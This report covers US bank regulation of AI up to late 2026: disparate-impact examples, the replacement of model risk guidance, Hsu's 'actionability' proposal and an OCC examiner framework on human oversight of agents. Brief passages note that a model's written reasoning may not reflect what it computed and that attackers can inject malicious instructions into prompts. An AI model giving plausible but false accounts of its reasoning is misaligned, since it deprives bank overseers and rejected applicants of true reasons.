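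The OCC warned in its 2021 handbook booklet on model risk that a model can be biased even when no single variable is, because of the "complex interactions typical of some models", including AI. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 rent their homes and 50 get paid weekly, so neither fact alone distinguishes the groups. But 40 people in the first group both rent and get paid weekly, compared with only 10 in the second. A model that refuses people with that combination would turn down 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, and a validator who tested the variables one at a time would miss the difference.

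The OCC's senior supervision official, Grovetta Gardineer, repeated the warning in November 2022 and linked the danger to poor model risk management, according to regreport.info's *OCC's top supervisor notes agency's focus on 'elevating fairness'* (2022). Greenfield had told Congress that biased decisions might go unnoticed until a pattern had formed and customers had been harmed. Both treated this as a problem that better testing could catch.

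Hsu said in 2023 that even an AI system that ignored race completely would produce unfair results for groups whose "baselines" differ. He called this the "impossibility theorem", a name from research on algorithms in criminal justice.

Suppose a bank's model sorts applicants into two bands. In the safer band 5 percent default, in the riskier band 35 percent do, and these rates are the same for everyone, whatever their group. The bank approves only the safer band. Two groups of 600 people apply:

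| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 120 (20%) | 60 (10%) |
| In the safer band, approved | 300 (50%) | 500 (83%) |
| In the riskier band, refused | 300 (50%) | 100 (17%) |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 195 | 65 |
| Share of all who would repay that the bank refuses | 41% (195 of 480) | 12% (65 of 540) |

The model treats applicants with equal risk the same way, and a given score indicates the same risk in both groups. But a reliable borrower in Group A is more than three times as likely to be rejected as one in Group B.

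The bank could equalize those chances by approving 211 people from Group A's riskier band. About 17 percent of its approved borrowers in Group A would then default, compared with 5 percent in Group B. The bank would also be applying different standards to the two groups, which is ordinarily the kind of discrimination the Act forbids most plainly. In work that Hsu cited, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that such a conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the model predicts perfectly. Whether the original result is "unfair", as Hsu put it, depends on which measure of fairness is used.

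Better prediction can still shrink the gap. If a new model split the riskier band into two equal halves, with default rates of 5 percent and 65 percent, and the bank approved the safer half, it would refuse about 11 percent of the reliable borrowers in Group A and 3 percent of those in Group B. This is why the search for alternatives mattered in disparate impact law. It is also the best argument for the chief executive's algorithm, which seemed able to identify good borrowers among people the old method had refused.

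### A binding rule for home valuations

The OCC went beyond guidance in one area, the automated valuation models that mortgage lenders often use to estimate what a house is worth from data such as recent sales nearby. In 2024 the OCC and five other federal agencies issued a rule on the quality of these models. It applies when lenders use them for certain credit decisions on mortgages secured by a borrower's main home, and when firms that package such mortgages into securities use them for some decisions.

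The rule requires lenders to have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulation of data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with nondiscrimination law. Congress required the first four in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the agencies added the fifth under their authority to include other factors.

These duties are legally binding, unlike the 2011 model risk guidance. But the rule lets each lender design its own tests, much as guidance would, and it holds the lender responsible even when another company built the model. The rule is weak evidence that the OCC thought AI needed binding rules in general, because the agencies were carrying out a 14-year-old instruction from Congress.

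### The retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact a lower priority in enforcement. In July the OCC announced that it would no longer consider disparate impact when examining banks, and the FDIC followed in August, as Alix (2025) reported in *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*. The OCC also crossed out the references to disparate impact in *Fair Lending* (2023), its booklet for examiners, as of July 14, 2025.

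OCC examiners still look for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. That test works better for a loan officer who favors one group than for a model that has no data on applicants' race. In the example of renters paid weekly, an examiner might find no disparate treatment, and would no longer ask whether another model could serve the same purpose with a smaller gap.

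In November 2025, the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B to provide that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate impact claims. For mortgages, banks also have to consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. Alix warned that disregarding disparate impact altogether could be a long-term mistake for banks. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Fair Housing Act regardless of what federal examiners do, and a later administration could restore the old examinations while today's loans are still outstanding.

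Neither the OCC's change nor the CFPB's proposal removed the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal. Examiners would look less closely at how an algorithm like the chief executive's affected different groups, but the bank would still have to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down.

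## Did banks need new guidance for AI?

Regulators put this question to the public shortly before Hsu took office. On March 31, 2021, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the CFPB and the credit union regulator published a request for information on financial institutions' use of AI. Agencies use such requests to gather views before deciding whether to issue rules or guidance. This one asked how banks dealt with explainability, data quality, models that update themselves, and overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that won't recur. An appendix listed the existing laws and guidance the agencies considered relevant.

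The agencies received more than 70 comments, and the OCC undertook a "gap analysis" of its guidance but does not appear to have published the result. The agencies issued no guidance specific to AI during Hsu's tenure. The closest the OCC came was its handbook booklet on model risk that August.

### What bank trade groups wanted

The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents the largest banks, told the agencies that new regulations were unnecessary. It considered the 2011 guidance flexible enough to cover AI and said banks were already applying it to problems such as explainability. It thought a rule specifically for AI would require a definition of AI, which would be difficult to write, and could hold back a technology that was still changing.

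But the institute did want the agencies to say in writing that banks could adapt the guidance to the risk of each AI model, as they had recently done for anti-money-laundering systems. It also wanted examiners to compare an AI model with the method it would replace, and not to burden a model merely because it was labeled AI. If a bank's old rules miss 30 of every 100 fraudulent payments and a machine-learning model misses 20, the model may make the bank safer even though staff understand it less well.

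The American Bankers Association (2021) asked the agencies to set up pilot programs for banks' use of AI, with voluntary participation.

Both groups stood to benefit from light regulation. They also wrote before ChatGPT was released, and the institute's examples mostly involved finding patterns in data, as in fraud detection and credit underwriting. Its confidence in existing controls is therefore weak evidence that they are adequate for chatbots and agents.

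### The case for existing guidance

Greenfield said in June 2022 that "there's a lot of existing guidance", and regulators took the same position after generative AI arrived. In January 2024 Hsu joined three other senior regulators for a public discussion in Washington, which American Banker covered in *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks*. CFPB Director Rohit Chopra said that fair lending law had no exception for fancy technology, so lenders could not use an AI system if they could not give reasons for refusing credit. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that banks using large language models had to meet the agencies' expectations on model risk.

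Barr also said that good results were not a sufficient defense. A chief executive who chose borrowers by throwing darts would not be practicing sound banking, he said, even if none of the loans defaulted. FDIC Chairman Martin Gruenberg urged caution about new legislation, which might disturb powers the agencies already had. His first rule for such legislation was "to do no harm", the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.

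Much of this was about legal authority, but even when an agency has all the power it needs over a chatbot, a bank may still be unsure how to test it.

The better argument for the 2011 guidance was practical. It set out what a bank should know about any model, so the agencies did not have to rewrite it for each new technique. Examiners and validators had used it for more than a decade. Because controls were supposed to match risk, a small lender did not have to control a marketing tool as tightly as a trading model.

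Other officials were less sure that existing guidance was enough. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in June 2024 that existing frameworks helped but that new issues remained. That November, Federal Reserve Governor Michelle Bowman asked whether the frameworks were sufficient.

### The case for something new

One objection was that the definition of a model, which depends on quantitative estimates, fits a chatbot poorly. Hsu described the practical result in an April 2026 podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026). About a year earlier, he had asked three banks how they were managing essentially the same AI product. One had given it to its model risk staff, another had treated it as software, and the third had sent it to its vendor oversight team. Hsu thought they should have begun by asking what the product was for and what could go wrong.

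Under the OCC's handbook, controls should match an AI system's risk, whatever the system is called. This rule was only a partial answer, because it helps a bank decide how strict to be but not what to test. For example, a vendor specialist may carefully check a chatbot supplier's finances without ever asking the chatbot a question.

Hsu also doubted that model risk management suited generative AI. He described it as gatekeeping, since a model has to pass tests before a bank can use it. This works for what he called "single purpose calculators", but a chatbot accepts anything a user can type.

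Banks also struggled to validate products whose vendors kept their training data and algorithms secret. In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (2026), Shannon Kelly, a former senior regulator who consults on AI and model risk, proposed a nonprofit self-regulatory organization that would examine such systems under strict nondisclosure agreements and certify them. Kelly argued that vendors would not give any private institution this access. Each bank would still test the system in its own setting, but would have much less validation work to do. Certificates would probably need frequent renewal, since vendors keep updating their models.

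Banks also complained that uncertainty kept them from using AI. The Consumer Bankers Association said in October 2025 that the existing framework was well placed to accommodate AI, but that banks and examiners needed a clear, consistent understanding of what regulators expected. The Bank Policy Institute, which had praised the framework's flexibility in 2021, later said that examiners sometimes applied outdated expectations and made banks hesitant, PYMNTS reported. It wanted regulators to also consider the risks of not innovating, because criminals were already using AI for fraud. It is hard to tell how much AI use this uncertainty prevented, since banks seldom announce the projects they drop.

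### Hsu's alternative to explainability

Hsu came to share the complaint about uncertainty. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Hsu (2025) called uncertainty over model risk management a barrier to adoption. He wanted regulators to update their expectations for generative AI and to tell banks they did not need to "unpack the black box".

During Hsu's tenure, the OCC had wanted banks to understand thoroughly how a model reached significant decisions, but he now argued that understanding a model's inner workings had mainly been useful for repairing it. When a conventional risk model fails, staff can trace the fault to a component, such as a wrong trading position, and correct it. Researchers cannot yet interpret a language model in a way that shows how to fix an error. Hsu therefore proposed "actionability" as the test, meaning that a bank can see enough of what a system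 did to diagnose and correct a failure.

One way to do this is to split a task into small steps with fixed prompts. Hsu's example was a money-laundering investigation with ten prompts. In separate steps, the AI system summarizes the transaction, checks it against warning signs and sanctions lists, scores the risk, proposes innocent and criminal explanations, drafts a report and recommends whether to file it. If the bank wrongly reports a customer because the system matched her name to someone else's on a sanctions list, a reviewer can find the step where that happened and change its prompt.

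Hsu also suggested reading the reasoning that some models write out before answering, and logging how agents interact. He acknowledged that written reasoning may not reflect what the model computed, that logs can be incomplete, and that attackers can insert malicious instructions into prompts.

His test suits errors that somebody notices. It is less useful for a model that performs well only because conditions have been good, which was one reason the OCC had wanted explainability. A lender must also still give the actual reasons for refusing credit. If the reasoning in a log is plausible but false, the reasons in the letter to the applicant may be false too.

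### From clarification to exclusion

The OCC revised its guidance, though not as Hsu had proposed. In April 2025, Acting Comptroller Rodney Hood kept to the established principles. In October, the OCC issued a clarification for community banks, which it defined as those with up to $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance had called it good practice to validate models fully at "some fixed interval", and some readers took this to mean every year. Even small, simple banks had carried out full annual validations or set up in-house modeling teams.

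The OCC said it did not require annual model validation. It also promised not to give a community bank negative feedback solely for how often or how extensively it validated its models, if the bank's choice was reasonable given its risks. The clarification does not mention AI, but it weakens the argument that the old guidance was proportionate, because the agencies had told banks in 2011 to match their effort to their risks and the OCC still had to clarify this 14 years later.

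On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. They limited the term "model" to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" and left out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. They expected the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and said that banks would not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. They excluded generative and agentic AI because these were "novel and rapidly evolving".

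A chatbot that answers questions about fees does not count as a model under the guidance, and banks no longer have to argue about whether it does. The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a model that estimates the chance of default.

A harder case is a language model that reads a loan file and produces a probability of default. Kelly took the exclusion to cover only generative and agentic AI that does not produce quantitative estimates, so this system would still fall under the guidance. Hsu thought the exclusion covered all generative AI and agents. The agencies' wording supports Hsu's reading, because they attached no condition about outputs. On his reading, two systems could produce the same estimate for the same loan, but only one would fall under the guidance because they use different technology. That departs from the technology-neutral approach that regulators had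 defended for years.

The exclusion did not exempt banks from managing these systems. The agencies wrote in a footnote, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. According to *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, a May 2026 note from the law firm Goodwin, the OCC expected banks might expand their use of such AI for material financial decisions. It also listed difficulties such as poor explainability and unsettled validation methods. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

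### Reactions to the exclusion

The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), supported the decision to stop applying the 2011 text to language models, because uncertainty had slowed careful adoption. But its author thought it risky to remove a framework without replacing it, since examiners would still ask how a bank tested its AI and who challenged the results.

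The author was most concerned about agents that work in sequence, because each one's output becomes the next one's input. If five agents are each right 98 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and go uncorrected, the sequence is right about 90 percent of the time. Testing each agent separately could miss this higher error rate.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argued that banks still had to face the risks, even if the technology was changing too fast for definitive guidance. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Banks therefore had to answer questions about a subject the agencies had just left out of their guidance.

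Hsu thought the exclusion raised the question of what guidance did apply. He urged banks to write detailed standards themselves rather than enjoy the lack of guidance. As a precedent, he cited the response to the 1998 collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund. Banks had treated their derivatives exposure to the fund much like ordinary lending risk. After the collapse, an industry group drew up better practices, which regulators in effect adopted. Hsu feared that without similar standards for AI, regulators would respond to the first AI crisis by relying even more on model risk management and human approvals. He has a stake in industry standards himself, as he co-chairs a financial services working group at ML Commons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Michael Hsu*.

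State officials moved faster than the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Later that month, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' direction on agentic AI.

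Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had usable tools. But in October, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, which she said could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

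### A framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework, published on November 4, 2026, to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' AI. An executive order from that autumn made "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's official term for AI, and the term does not imply more-than-human ability. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance covers other AI. OCC staff prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

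The OCC said that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework's advice is full of "may" and "could". Banks will probably study it anyway. Morrison Foerster told clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

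The OCC (2026) sorted 16 components into six "pillars". The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical fee chatbot that can issue refunds:

| Pillar | What it covers | Fee chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may refund fees of up to $50 but not move other money |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | Cost of mistaken refunds and whether the bank can reverse them |
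| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorized or unsafe actions | Employees approve larger refunds |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager reviews errors and complaints |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps operating | Staff can switch the chatbot off and take calls |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Tests after each vendor update, checked by auditors |

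The framework also illustrates how a bank could sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the potential consequences, how much power to act it has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC noted that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how well staff can explain the system. The fee chatbot would probably move up a tier when it gained the power to issue refunds, even with the same underlying model.

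Hsu had similarly argued in 2024 that controls should tighten as AI moves from advising people to acting for them. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC also suggested approvals at "meaningful lifecycle gates". Staged approval is common in risk management, so the resemblance does not show that Hsu influenced the framework. Hsu also wanted banks to set their gates in advance, whereas the OCC let them decide whether to have any.

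Examiners are not to treat SI as a separate risk category, and banks need not define a separate appetite for SI risk, or how much of it they are willing to take. The OCC reasoned that AI creates or worsens risks that banks already track, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This is largely compatible with Hsu's view that AI does not fit existing categories, although the two appear to conflict. The OCC was classifying the harm, and a mistaken refund is an operational loss whether a person or a chatbot issues it. Hsu was objecting to the way banks hand the whole system to one existing team, which applies its usual tests.

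They differ more on human approval. The OCC distinguished a "human in the loop", who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. It said the choice could depend on the stakes, the system's autonomy and the volume of its work. By April 2026 Hsu had come to doubt the value of frequent approvals, because agents act too fast and people soon click "yes" without reading. He preferred to limit in advance what information and tools an agent can use, and to have other AI systems check every step, though he warned that this would be expensive. An employee can read each request if a chatbot issues a dozen large refunds a day, but not if it issues thousands.
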